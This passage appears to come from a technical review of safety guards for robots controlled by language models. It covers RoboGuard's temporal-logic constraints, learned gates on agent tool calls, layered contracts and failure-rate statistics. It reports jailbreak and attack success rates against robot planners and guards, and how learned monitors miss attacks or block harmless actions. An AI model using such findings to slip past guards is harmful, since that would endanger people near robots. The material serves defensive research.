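| Recognition of objects and people | Never mix bleach with ammonia | What each bottle contains |
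| Intention or consent | Never film people without their agreement | Whether they have agreed |
| Intention or consent | Never take a walking frame from someone who wants to keep it | What its owner wants |

The rule about doses shows that a measurable rule can take the past into account. Ray analyses a similar rule for payments, which caps the total that an agent may send to any one recipient in a day. A small program can enforce it exactly with a counter for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot change. Such checks can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that checked a software agent's tool calls against database records. They improved safety, and they raised the share of tasks the agent completed by blocking changes that would have corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

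The second group is usually where a guard starts to depend on a learned component. The kettle guard would need a neural network to detect hands, much as the drone's guard needs one to detect people. Suppose the network misses one hand in 200, and a hand is under the spout once a week in each home. The network would then miss a hand about once every four years in a single home, and about 50 times a week across 10,000 homes. Proving that the guard's code is correct would not change either figure. Ramnauth and colleagues find the same dependence in guardrails for language models, where many of the checks are learned and make mistakes.

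An integrator can sometimes replace recognition with measurement. A barcode reader can identify a bottle of bleach, and a laser scanner can stop an arm when anything comes close, without having to recognize a person. But the barcode is wrong if someone has refilled the bottle with something else, and the scanner also stops the arm for a passing trolley.

No sensor measures consent or intention directly, but people can record them. Ray includes a rule that an agent must send nothing after the user withdraws its access. The withdrawal is a recorded event, so a program can enforce this rule exactly. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A guard could check the maintenance calendar, but it would then enforce a rule about the calendar. The electrician may be running late, or the person who made the entry may have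 lied. Similarly, a patient who pressed "agree" may not have understood the question or may have changed her mind since.

### The trade-off between missed harms and false blocks

The kettle example leads to a general argument about fixed rules:

1. Some harmful acts differ from harmless ones only in their context.
2. A fixed rule can depend only on the variables that the machine's sensors and records supply.
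3. If those variables have the same values in a harmful case and a harmless one, the rule gives the same decision in both.
4. In such cases, the rule must therefore either miss the harm or block the harmless act.

The third step follows from the definition of a deterministic guard, so only the first two are open to objection. The first may not hold for a machine with a narrow job. If a barrier keeps hands out of the drinks machine, for example, every pour it can make is harmless. The usual response to the second step is to add a sensor, which works if its readings differ between the two cases and someone can write a rule for them. A camera's readings do differ between a hand and a mug, but they consist of millions of pixel values, and nobody can manually specify which combinations show a hand. If a language model writes the rule instead, the code that enforces it still has only the same readings.

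Ray uses a standard result in statistics to calculate how many harms a rule must miss or how many harmless acts it must block, which the argument does not establish. The information available to the guard and the share of harms that the integrator will accept missing determine the minimum share of harmless acts that the guard must block. No rule or combination of rules can go below this minimum with the same information.

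If the kettle guard measures only tilt and flow, which are the same for harmful and harmless pours, it can do no better than blocking pours at random. It blocks at least as large a share of harmless pours as of harmful ones. To miss only 1 per cent of harmful pours, it has to block at least 99 per cent of harmless ones.

Suppose the integrator adds a simple proximity sensor under the spout, with the following readings.

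| Reading | Share of harmful pours | Share of harmless pours |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 60% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% |
| High | 70% | 10% |

The best rule first blocks the reading that most strongly indicates harm. Here that is a high reading, which is seven times as common in harmful pours as in harmless ones. A guard that blocks only high readings misses 30 per cent of harmful pours and blocks 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it also blocks medium readings, it misses 5 per cent and blocks 40 per cent. The sensor gives the integrator better options, but the integrator still has to choose between missing more harmful pours and blocking more harmless ones.

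The same limit applies to a language model. If it received only the tilt and flow, it would do no better than a rule that blocked pours at random. Its advantage in a kitchen comes from the camera image and from training that lets it get more information from it than a handwritten rule could.

A model used as a gate also has to trade the risk of allowing harmful actions against the risk of blocking harmless ones. Ray tested such gates on a software agent that attackers tried to mislead. Over 949 trials, a gate based on a small language model with 3 billion parameters reduced the attack success rate from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent. But it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A second gate, based on a model with 7 billion parameters, blocked only 12 per cent of calls, but the attack success rate of 3.2 per cent was not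 clearly different from the rate without a gate. Larger models might do better, but these results give no reason to expect a gate to stop most attacks without also blocking many harmless calls.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, and 5 succeeded only with it. An integrator therefore cannot work out the effect of a guard from recordings of a robot that ran without one.

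### Capping speed and force

Even if the argument holds, missing a harmful blow matters less when the robot is too slow and weak to do much damage. With the masses and stiffness used earlier for an industrial arm striking a hand, the peak force is about 207 newtons for each metre per second of speed, so a cap of 0.25 metres a second limits the blow to about 52 newtons. The cap works whether the planner misjudged the scene or followed a malicious order, and it needs no camera.

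But the same slow arm can pour boiling water from a kettle onto the hand. Suppose 50 grams of water a second fall 10 centimetres. The water lands at √(2 × 9.81 × 0.1) = 1.4 metres a second and presses on the hand with a force of 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07 newtons. That is less than a thousandth of a 100-newton limit, yet boiling water can burn skin badly within a second. A cap limits only the damage that depends on the quantity it caps. To prevent scalds, the integrator would have to cap the water temperature at perhaps 40°C, which would prevent the robot from making tea.

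A force limit can also prevent the robot from helping. Holding up a 60-kilogram person takes about 590 newtons, almost six times the 100-newton limit, so a care robot that kept to the limit could not lift a fallen patient.

Caps are still useful to a guard that has to make uncertain judgements. Suppose the guard estimates that an action has a probability p of causing harm. If a missed harm costs L and a false block costs w, a simple version of Ray's decision rule blocks the action when

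pL > (1 − p)w.

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the guard should block any action with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. If a speed cap makes injuries milder, so that a missed harm is only 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The guard can then allow many harmless actions that it would otherwise block.

### Guards with broad understanding

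Sinha and colleagues suggest that the guards for general-purpose robots may have to be "safety generalists" that understand hazards across the full range of tasks the robots perform. Their main reason is that nobody can list all the common-sense limits in advance. A home robot should not serve peanuts to someone allergic to them, leave a blanket on a heater or put plastic on a stove, and each new object in the house adds more such rules.

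Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test such a guard. With present methods, a guard of this breadth would almost certainly be a large learned model, so it could misjudge the same scenes that the planner misjudges. The paper concedes that no set of defences will stop a new attack by a determined adversary. It also says that hardware limits what software can achieve. For example, a robot that cannot smell will not detect spoiled milk before serving it, however much information about food its model contains.

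In the article republished by the Oxford Martin School, Barez calls for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. He is concerned partly because he and his colleagues, in tests, got AI-controlled robots to take dangerous actions that the models' safety training should have prevented. A zone or brake outside the model would still work after such an attack.

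However, neither of these layers fully deals with his kettle example. A zone around a person moves with the person, so the guard has to detect people. That requires the learned component again, unless a scanner stops the arm for every object. A zone wide enough to keep boiling water away from a child would also stop the robot from handing the child a cup. If an emergency brake freezes the arm mid-pour, the kettle stays tilted and the water keeps running, so the fallback action would have to turn the kettle upright before the arm stopped.

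Barez also co-wrote the paper in which Robey and colleagues call for guardrails that take account of context, so he does not seem to want physical layers to replace judgement. He disagrees with Sinha and colleagues mostly about how much a robot's safety should depend on that judgement. Kim and colleagues describe a related design problem, deciding how cautious each layer should be, which they call conservatism allocation. For the kettle, an integrator could set fixed limits on the arm's speed and the amount of water in each pour, and have a model judge from the camera image whether the way is clear. A valve that released one cup at a time would limit the harm if the model made a mistake, but one cup of boiling water is enough to scald a child.

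## Designs in which a model writes the rule and code enforces it

A language model can also make its judgement before the robot acts, by writing rules for the scene that ordinary code can check. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RoboGuard. The integrator supplies a list of the robot's commands and a few general rules in English, such as "do not physically harm anyone". While the robot works, a separate language model reads the rules and the world model, which is the robot's stored map of its surroundings. The language model then writes constraints about the particular people, objects and places on the map, and code checks the planner's commands against them.

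The separate model never receives the user's request, so wording that misleads the planner does not reach it. The code that applies the constraints is a deterministic guard, but it can stop only what they forbid.

### Constraints in temporal logic

RoboGuard's constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. Each basic statement stands for a command the robot could carry out. If its only command is `goto` and the map has two regions, there are two basic statements, `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`. Each is true at the steps of the plan where the robot carries out that command. Operators combine these statements into rules.

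| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!a` | a is false at this step |
| `a & b` | a and b are both true |
| `a -> b` | if a is true, b is true |
| `X a` | a is true at the next step |
| `G a` | a is true at this step and every later one |
| `F a` | a is true at this step or some later one |
| `a U b` | b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that |

The constraint `G(!goto(person_1))` means that the robot must never go to person 1. The basic statements can also describe the scene. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, the rule `(jar_on_support) U (jar_closed)` requires a jar to stay on the table until its lid is closed.

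### One plan through the algorithm

If a user orders a robot to drive into someone and the planner returns the plan `goto(desk_1)`, `goto(person_1)`, RoboGuard handles the plan in four steps.

1. The separate model reads the rule against harming people, finds a person on the map and writes `G(!goto(person_1))`. It does the same for the other rules, and the software joins all the formulas with "and".
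2. The software converts the result into an automaton, which is a list of states with a table of moves between them. For this constraint, two states are enough, "no violation" and "violation". The automaton starts in the first, and `goto(person_1)` moves it to the second, which it can't leave.
3. The software feeds the plan to the automaton one command at a time. After `goto(desk_1)` it is still in "no violation". After `goto(person_1)` it is in "violation".
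4. The software checks the final state. Because this is "violation", it rejects the plan.

A plan with only the first command would have passed unchanged. Steps 2 to 4 use no language model, so the same plan and constraints always give the same decision.

The method can also check some rules about what must eventually happen. To keep a robot from blocking an exit, RoboGuard's model wrote

`G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`,

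which requires any visit to the doorway to be followed at some point by a different command. A plan that ends with `goto(doorway_1)` fails. Unlike Schneider's monitors, RoboGuard can check this "eventually" rule, because it has the whole plan before the robot moves. But if a wheel jams in the doorway, the rest of the plan never happens.

RoboGuard's published algorithm returns the whole plan if it satisfies every constraint, and otherwise returns only the constraints. This is cruder than Ravichandran and colleagues' description, which says that RoboGuard follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows. In the example, the robot would not go to the desk either unless the planner wrote a new plan.

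### Results against harmful requests

The researchers tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the planner and the separate model. They gave RoboGuard three rules, on privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The test used seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and hitting a person, each worded ten ways. They ran these 70 prompts in a small indoor setting, a large indoor setting and an outdoor setting, for a total of 210 simulated evaluations per attack.

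| Request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful order | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Simple attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Strongest attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Strongest attack, using RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| Strongest attack, using the map and RoboGuard's internal data | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner on its own refused nearly all unsafe orders that were stated plainly, but it mostly failed to refuse them under attack. RoboGuard still stopped about 95 per cent of attempts when the attacker had full information about it. The paper does not explain the figure of 0.1 per cent, which is puzzling because a single unsafe plan in 210 would already be 0.5 per cent.

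The team also ran 35 harmful prompts on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The strongest attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, though 35 trials are too few to establish a failure rate near zero. In one trial, the user ordered the robot to find a person and drive into them. Nobody was on the map yet, so RoboGuard had no constraint about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot's sensors detected someone, the separate model wrote a constraint and the software blocked the next plan. Ravichandran and colleagues think RoboGuard did better on the robot than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder.

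The robot completed every safe task, with or without RoboGuard. Each kind of setting had ten of these tasks, such as finding a place to sit or counting the chairs, and few required the robot to approach a person or a dangerous object. In one published example, the separate model forbade the robot from entering an area because someone was there, and from inspecting a hammer, a drill or a knife. Under those constraints, RoboGuard could have wrongly blocked a user's request to come over or to look for a lost drill.

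An integrator can adapt RoboGuard by editing a sentence. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule so the robot could look for victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. The strongest attack then succeeded in 97.5 per cent of cases without RoboGuard and 2.5 per cent with it.

### A guarantee that depends on the constraints

The paper states that the check always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications". The code stops every plan that breaks a constraint, but it stops every harmful plan only if each one breaks a constraint, which depends on the model and the map.

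One experiment tested RoboGuard with and without the step-by-step reasoning its model normally does before writing each constraint. In the simulated office building, the strongest attack succeeded in 4.3 per cent of cases with this reasoning and in 12.8 per cent without it. The researchers also raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, which makes the model's output more random. This made no difference with reasoning, but without it the rate rose to 25.7 per cent. The three rates match 3, 9 and 18 of the 70 prompts. The checking code was the same each time, so the extra failures came from worse constraints. In an example from the paper, the model without reasoning wrote no constraint about a person on the map and banned the doorway completely. The first error would let a harmful plan through, and the second would block safe ones.

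Even the constraints written with reasoning can be wrong. For the doorway, the model explained that the robot "must leave immediately", but the operator `F` allows it to leave at any later step. The operator `X` would have required a different command at the next step. Neither formula includes the robot's position, so the plan `goto(doorway_1)`, `inspect(door_1)` satisfies both even though the robot may still be standing in the doorway at the end.

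The constraint `G(!goto(person_1))` has a similar gap. In the robot's documentation, `goto` takes a region as its destination, so the robot could reach the person by going to the region where they are standing. In a longer example, the model did forbid that region as a destination. But `goto` also plans the route, so the robot could still cross that region on the way to another. A controller that keeps the robot at a distance from people would have to prevent a collision there.

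*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that if the translation from language to logic is wrong, the software that follows will correctly carry out the wrong task. The survey recommends accepting only formulas with valid syntax. An integrator could also have code reject any constraint that names a place missing from the map. Neither check would catch an `F` ("eventually") that should have been an `X` ("next"), because both formulas are valid.

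The map can also be wrong. If the robot's camera misses a person, the separate model has no basis for writing a constraint about them. Ravichandran and colleagues list this as a main limitation, along with LTL's poor fit for cases where safety depends on continuous motion. The formulas above don't include distances or speeds, so a robot that brushes past someone at full speed can satisfy all of them.

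A plan can also satisfy every constraint without doing what the user asked. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wanted two trucks to move at the same time. When the software reported a possible collision, the planner sometimes made them move one after the other. These plans were safe and passed the check, but the researchers counted them as failures.

### What other designs leave to a model

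The Safety Chip, which Yang, Raman, Shah and Tellex published in 2023, leaves less to a model than RoboGuard does. People write each safety instruction, a language model translates it into LTL, and code checks the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues object that people cannot list the constraints for surroundings they don't know in advance. However, a person can review a short list of fixed formulas before the robot starts, which is impractical when a model writes new ones every time the map changes. This review is necessary because many translation tools need people to correct their output, as Huang and colleagues note in their paper on a safety agent for robots.

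*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, in which a model lists the hazards of a request and people write the rules for dealing with each kind of hazard. The model first lists hazards from the command alone, then adds those that arise from the surroundings and from the person the robot is serving. Code applies a fixed series of tests to this list. It rejects a request with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as a request to throw a knife at someone. If a hazard has no rule yet, or if important information is missing, SafeGate stops and asks. For example, if told to "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", it might ask how old she is.

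If none of the tests applies, SafeGate authorises the task, so a hazard that the model left off its list leads to neither a rejection nor a question. Obi and colleagues criticise designs like the Safety Chip for catching only what an engineer thought to check for, but SafeGate itself catches only the hazards that the model identified. The model's list may be longer than an engineer's, but it is harder to inspect beforehand.

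A reachability filter calculates every position the robot could reach while carrying out a command and rejects the command if any of them is forbidden. It leaves no part of the rule to a model. Suppose a planner orders a wheeled robot to drive forward at 1 metre a second for two seconds. If its speed can be off by 10 per cent and its heading by 5 degrees, it will end up between 1.8 and 2.2 metres ahead and up to 19 centimetres to either side. The filter checks that whole area and the path leading to it, allowing for the robot's width. The result is valid only if the real errors stay within the assumed limits. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) includes filters that estimate the reachable area from data. Reachability filters check the continuous motion that LTL leaves out, but someone still has to decide which areas are forbidden.

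### Contracts between layers

In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single checkpoint is enough and propose linking several checks by *contracts*. A contract states what a layer assumes and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water where needed. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's permissions and the home's policies. The operational layer assumes the plan is authorised and checks the surroundings. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and caps the speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer assumes the robot is working in conditions it was designed for, and uses barrier functions and monitors to limit force and prevent collisions. A language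 model's judgement is most useful in the user layer, where the check concerns what the caregiver meant. Bensalem and colleagues point out that RoboGuard and the Safety Chip use the map to write constraints, but never to decide whether the robot should be operating there.

Each guarantee holds only with some probability. If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities for the user, operational and functional layers, the probability that all three hold is at least

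p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

In the paper's illustration, the three layers succeed in 95, 90 and 92 per cent of runs. They therefore fail in 5, 10 and 8 per cent, so at most 23 per cent of runs contain a failure, however the failures are related, and the probability that all three layers succeed is at least 0.77. Knowing how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded allows a better estimate. If those rates are 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer, as the paper assumes, the probability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

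Another of the paper's formulas gives 0.83 as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. The formula starts from 0.77 and adds 0.02, the assumed probability that both layers in a pair fail, for each of the three pairs. This sum wrongly includes the 0.004 probability that all three layers fail, and subtracting it gives the exact value of 0.826. The paper's other exact calculation gives 0.857 because its illustrative inputs are inconsistent with those used for the first. The simplest formula is correct, and integrators should rely on that one.

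One weak layer limits the whole system. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer's probability to 0.75, the lower bound drops to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' probabilities to 0.99 raises the bound only to 0.73, because each layer guards against different dangers.

Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification and do not claim that the bounds can certify a robot yet. The steps of a language model's run depend on one another, so standard statistics for independent trials do not apply. An integrator would also have to remeasure the probabilities whenever the provider changed the model.

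### The case for modular guardrails

In a February 2026 position paper, Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three dimensions. *Action safety* means staying within physical limits, such as those on force and distance. *Decision safety* means choosing actions that make sense in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree. A robot could avoid every collision and fetch the right object, yet move so abruptly that people no longer feel safe near it. They class RoboGuard as a tool for decision safety, and say that such tools cannot guarantee physical safety while the robot moves.

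Kim and colleagues disagree with researchers who would train safety into the model itself, arguing that training, however good, puts no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. Those researchers can point to training methods that greatly reduce harmful outputs, and to the difficulty of listing every hazard in rules outside the model.

One proposed design uses monitors that assess risk and pass the results to two gates. A *decision gate* screens plans and can ask for a new plan or a clarification. An *action gate* corrects motor commands, and its corrections are final. In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitors set a zone around the child with a radius of 1 metre, compared with 0.3 metres if a collision were the only risk. The action gate keeps the robot out of this zone, slows it down and sends it to a surface farther away.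 A simple ban on hot objects near children would instead make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. Code enforces the distance, although a model may have to recognise the child and the hot pan.

The reply is convincing for action safety, because a speed limit or a keep-out zone can work without a language model. It is weaker for decision safety, where the guard usually contains a language model too. Kim and colleagues say the guard should share no parameters or training goals with the model it checks, but they acknowledge that models from different companies often share training data and may make the same mistakes. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o for both the guard and the model it checked. The position paper has no experiment that compares a guarded robot with one whose developers spent the same effort on training.

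### Later tests of RoboGuard

Two comparisons from 2026 found much higher failure rates for RoboGuard than its developers did. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* repeated the 70-prompt test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same year, instead of GPT-4o.

| Method | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 10.00% | 72.86% |
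| SafePlan | 7.14% | 91.43% |
| A model that judges the plan directly | 2.86% | 85.71% |
| RuleGraph | 0.00% | 100.00% |

Writing a rule in logic is of little use if the model writes the wrong rule. A model that simply judged the plan did better than RoboGuard on both measures, although RoboGuard's 10 per cent is only seven prompts. The people who designed RuleGraph also wrote the paper, so they had a reason to want it to win.

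*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested several guards against five attacks, with GPT-4o as the planner. RoboGuard initially failed to detect 82 per cent of the attacks, but only 24 per cent ended in a physical hazard. According to the paper, RoboGuard's replanning can steer the robot away from harm even after RoboGuard has missed a violation. Safe tasks took 2.77 times as long with RoboGuard as with no guard, and 4.45 times as long with *RoboSafe* (2025), the slowest guard. The attacks and tasks differ from those in the original study, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the original study's 2.3 per cent does not hold under other conditions.

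### Models that output motor commands directly

RoboGuard can only check plans made of named commands, such as `goto(person_1)`. A vision-language-action model produces movements instead, so RoboGuard has no commands to check. Ravichandran and colleagues say these models need their own guards.

Most published designs filter a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts RoboGuard, which relies on slow reasoning, with AEGIS, a fast collision filter based on control barrier functions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists similar filters, including one whose constraints depend on what the objects are. In such a filter, a model can identify the objects while code enforces the distance from them.

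Another approach applies a logical rule while the arm moves. *STeP* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to measured quantities and times, so a rule can specify how close the arm may come to an object and for how long. Its developers added requirements such as forbidden regions to manipulation tasks. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model without these rules, often completed the task but broke the added requirements.

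A filter can also disrupt the model it protects. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that these models learn from demonstrations, and that a filter's corrections can move the robot into situations the demonstrations did not cover. For example, if a filter pushes an arm sideways to avoid a cup, the model receives a camera image unlike those it trained on, and its next movement may be worse. The filter may then have to intervene again, and the arm can stay safe without ever finishing the task. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations so that the model learns to continue from such positions.

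## How often each kind of limit fails, and how anyone can know

Engineers rate the safety stop on a robot arm in dangerous failures per hour. Researchers who test a language model's refusals, or a system like RoboGuard, report failures per attempt, and they often choose attempts meant to cause failures. An integrator who uses both in one product cannot compare the two rates directly, and they rest on very different evidence.

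### Failures per hour and failures per attempt

ISO 13849 gives each performance level a range for the average rate of dangerous failures. The ranges below come from a 2019 guide to the standard's 2015 edition by IFA, a German institute for occupational safety. A draft from ISO (2026) refers to a newer edition, from 2023.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Years of continuous running per failure |
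|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, but it injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time. At the hourly failure rate for level d, the stops on 10,000 arms that each run for 4,000 hours a year would fail dangerously between 4 and 40 times a year in total.

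*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends an hourly failure rate for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. The second measure fits refusal, because a planner has nothing to refuse until someone gives it a harmful order.

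To convert one measure into the other, an integrator has to know how often the demands arrive. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o on its own produced unsafe plans for 1.25 per cent of plainly worded harmful orders. How many unsafe plans such a model produces per hour depends almost entirely on what its users ask it to do.

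| Harmful orders | Average time between misses | Misses per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 80 years | 1.4 |
| One a day | 80 days | 521 |
| One a minute | 80 minutes | 750,000 |

The top row falls within the range for level c, and the bottom row is 7,500 times the upper limit for level a. (No model would earn a performance level from a low rate alone, since the standard also sets requirements for software and design.)

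The formula also assumes that p is the same for every order, but an attacker rewords an order after each refusal and can reuse any wording that works. The strongest attack on the same planner had a 92.3 per cent success rate, but that figure does not measure how many users would try it.

Converting an hourly failure rate into failures per demand requires an assumption about how often the part is tested. Suppose a guard's cut-off relay breaks unnoticed 0.5 times per million hours. If a technician tests it once a year, a broken relay goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the relay will be broken for about 1 in 460 of the harmful commands that reach it. With a daily self-test, the figure is about 1 in 170,000.

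### What a test without failures supports

When a test ends with no failures, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

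RoboGuard blocked all 35 attacks on a physical robot. With so few trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 8.2 per cent, or about one in 12. In simulation, the same attack got past RoboGuard 2.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, all 35 attacks would be blocked about 44 per cent of the time, so the trials on the robot don't show that RoboGuard works better there than in simulation.

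The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that arise in use. Researchers often write a few harmful requests and reword each one several times. Suppose a guard blocks all 70 prompts in a test made of seven requests, each worded ten ways. If its success depends on the wording, the bound on its failure rate is about 4 per cent. If its success depends only on the request, the test amounts to seven trials, and the bound is 35 per cent. Repeated trials of one attack also give no bound for an attack that someone invents later.

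The same rule applies to hours. To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, the upper limit of level d, a machine would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without failing. A hundred identical machines could finish in about three and a half years if their software stayed the same throughout.

### Why testing runs out

Aviation has a much harder target. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would still run for 114 years before the first failure.

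Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is therefore only an even chance of 1,000 more. An observer who started with a strong belief that the program is reliable could be more confident, but that belief would need its own evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours wants an even chance of a million clean hours, and has to believe almost from the start that the program is that reliable.

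Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because frequent faults appear first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that engineers tested and repaired through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

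Computers can now run simulated tests much faster. If a planner takes two seconds to answer an order, 100 copies could answer 3 million orders in 17 hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back on the authors' earlier argument, accepts that such testing has become feasible. It says the doubt is now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of judging whether each result is correct. To test refusals, someone would have to write or generate 3 million realistic orders and decide which ones the planner should have refused. If another language model does both jobs, the result depends on that model's judgement.

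### Evidence for a small guard

Engineers calculate a safety relay's failure rate from the measured lifetimes of its parts, since nobody runs a relay for hundreds of years before selling it. IFA advises taking those lifetimes from the manufacturer's data sheets where possible. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or 1.14 times per million hours, which is slightly too often for level d. If two such relays can each cut the power, and a technician tests both once a year, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is 0.011 double failures per million hours.

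The calculation assumes that the relays fail independently. If damp, heat or a short circuit causes 2 per cent of the failures and disables both relays at once, this adds 0.023 double failures per million hours, twice the rate from coincidence alone. ISO 13849 therefore requires designers of redundant circuits to take measures against shared causes. Designers score points for eight typical measures and need at least 65 out of 100. The usual calculations also assume that failure rates stay constant over time, and a draft ISO technical report leaves users to verify this for their own system.

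Component data does not cover the guard's program, because software does not wear out. Any faults are already in the program, and engineers look for them by inspection, testing and mathematical proof. These methods work best on small programs. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that proof and accurate reliability analysis are practical only if designers plan for them by keeping the number of interacting parts low. The drone's position rule is small enough for these methods, but a planner with billions of parameters is not.

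A proof supports a different kind of claim than a test does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that good practice and proof are evidence that a program has no faults at all. An assessor can express this as a probability that the program is fault-free, such as 99 per cent, but cannot convert it into a rate of failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

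Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect object to giving any probability for design faults, because people may use the numbers to deceive themselves. Others argue that regulators are right to approve software based on the methods used to write it, because nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which methods lead to fewer accidents, and that this is itself a question about probabilities.

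None of this evidence shows that the guard has the right rule. A valid proof would not have helped the drone that measured its height from a rooftop, and neither would good component data. IFA warns that even the best failure figures are no use if the designers overlooked something fundamental or the product is in the wrong environment. A relay at level d will reliably cut the power when the guard signals it to, even if the guard's map is wrong.

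### Two layers and their shared errors

Suppose the model misses 1 in 80 harmful orders, and a guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the resulting commands. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

1/80 × 1/1,000 = 1/80,000.

Now suppose the integrator measured both rates with correct data about the surroundings. In use, the planner and the guard share a world model, and in 1 of every 500 harmful cases it misleads both, perhaps because the camera missed a person behind a pipe. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, add such shared causes with the formula

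C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

where C is the probability of a shared error and p_A and p_B are the failure rates of the two layers without one. Here the result is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0000125, or about 1 in 497. That is 160 times the rate calculated by multiplication alone, and improving either layer would barely change it.

| Improvement | Harmful orders that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 497 |
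| A model that misses a tenth as many | 1 in 500 |
| A guard that never misses | 1 in 500 |
| A world model that misleads both layers a tenth as often | 1 in 4,700 |

The integrator should therefore buy a separate sensor for the guard. Littlewood and Rushby cite the Qantas accident, in which false sensor data reached the flight computers, as a warning that sensor processing can cause a design to fail even when its channels are otherwise separate.

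A simulation that gives both layers the true positions of people will never reveal this shared error. A test with the real camera would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it within 1,500 harmful orders. To support the figure of 1 in 80,000 by testing the layers together, the integrator would need to run 240,000 harmful orders without a failure.

Layers that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of harmful orders involve someone half hidden by equipment. The model misses 1 in 8 of these and the guard misses 1 in 100, and neither misses an easier case. Overall, the model misses 1 in 80 harmful orders and the guard misses 1 in 1,000. Both miss the same order in 0.1 × 1/8 × 1/100 of cases, or 1 in 8,000, which is ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

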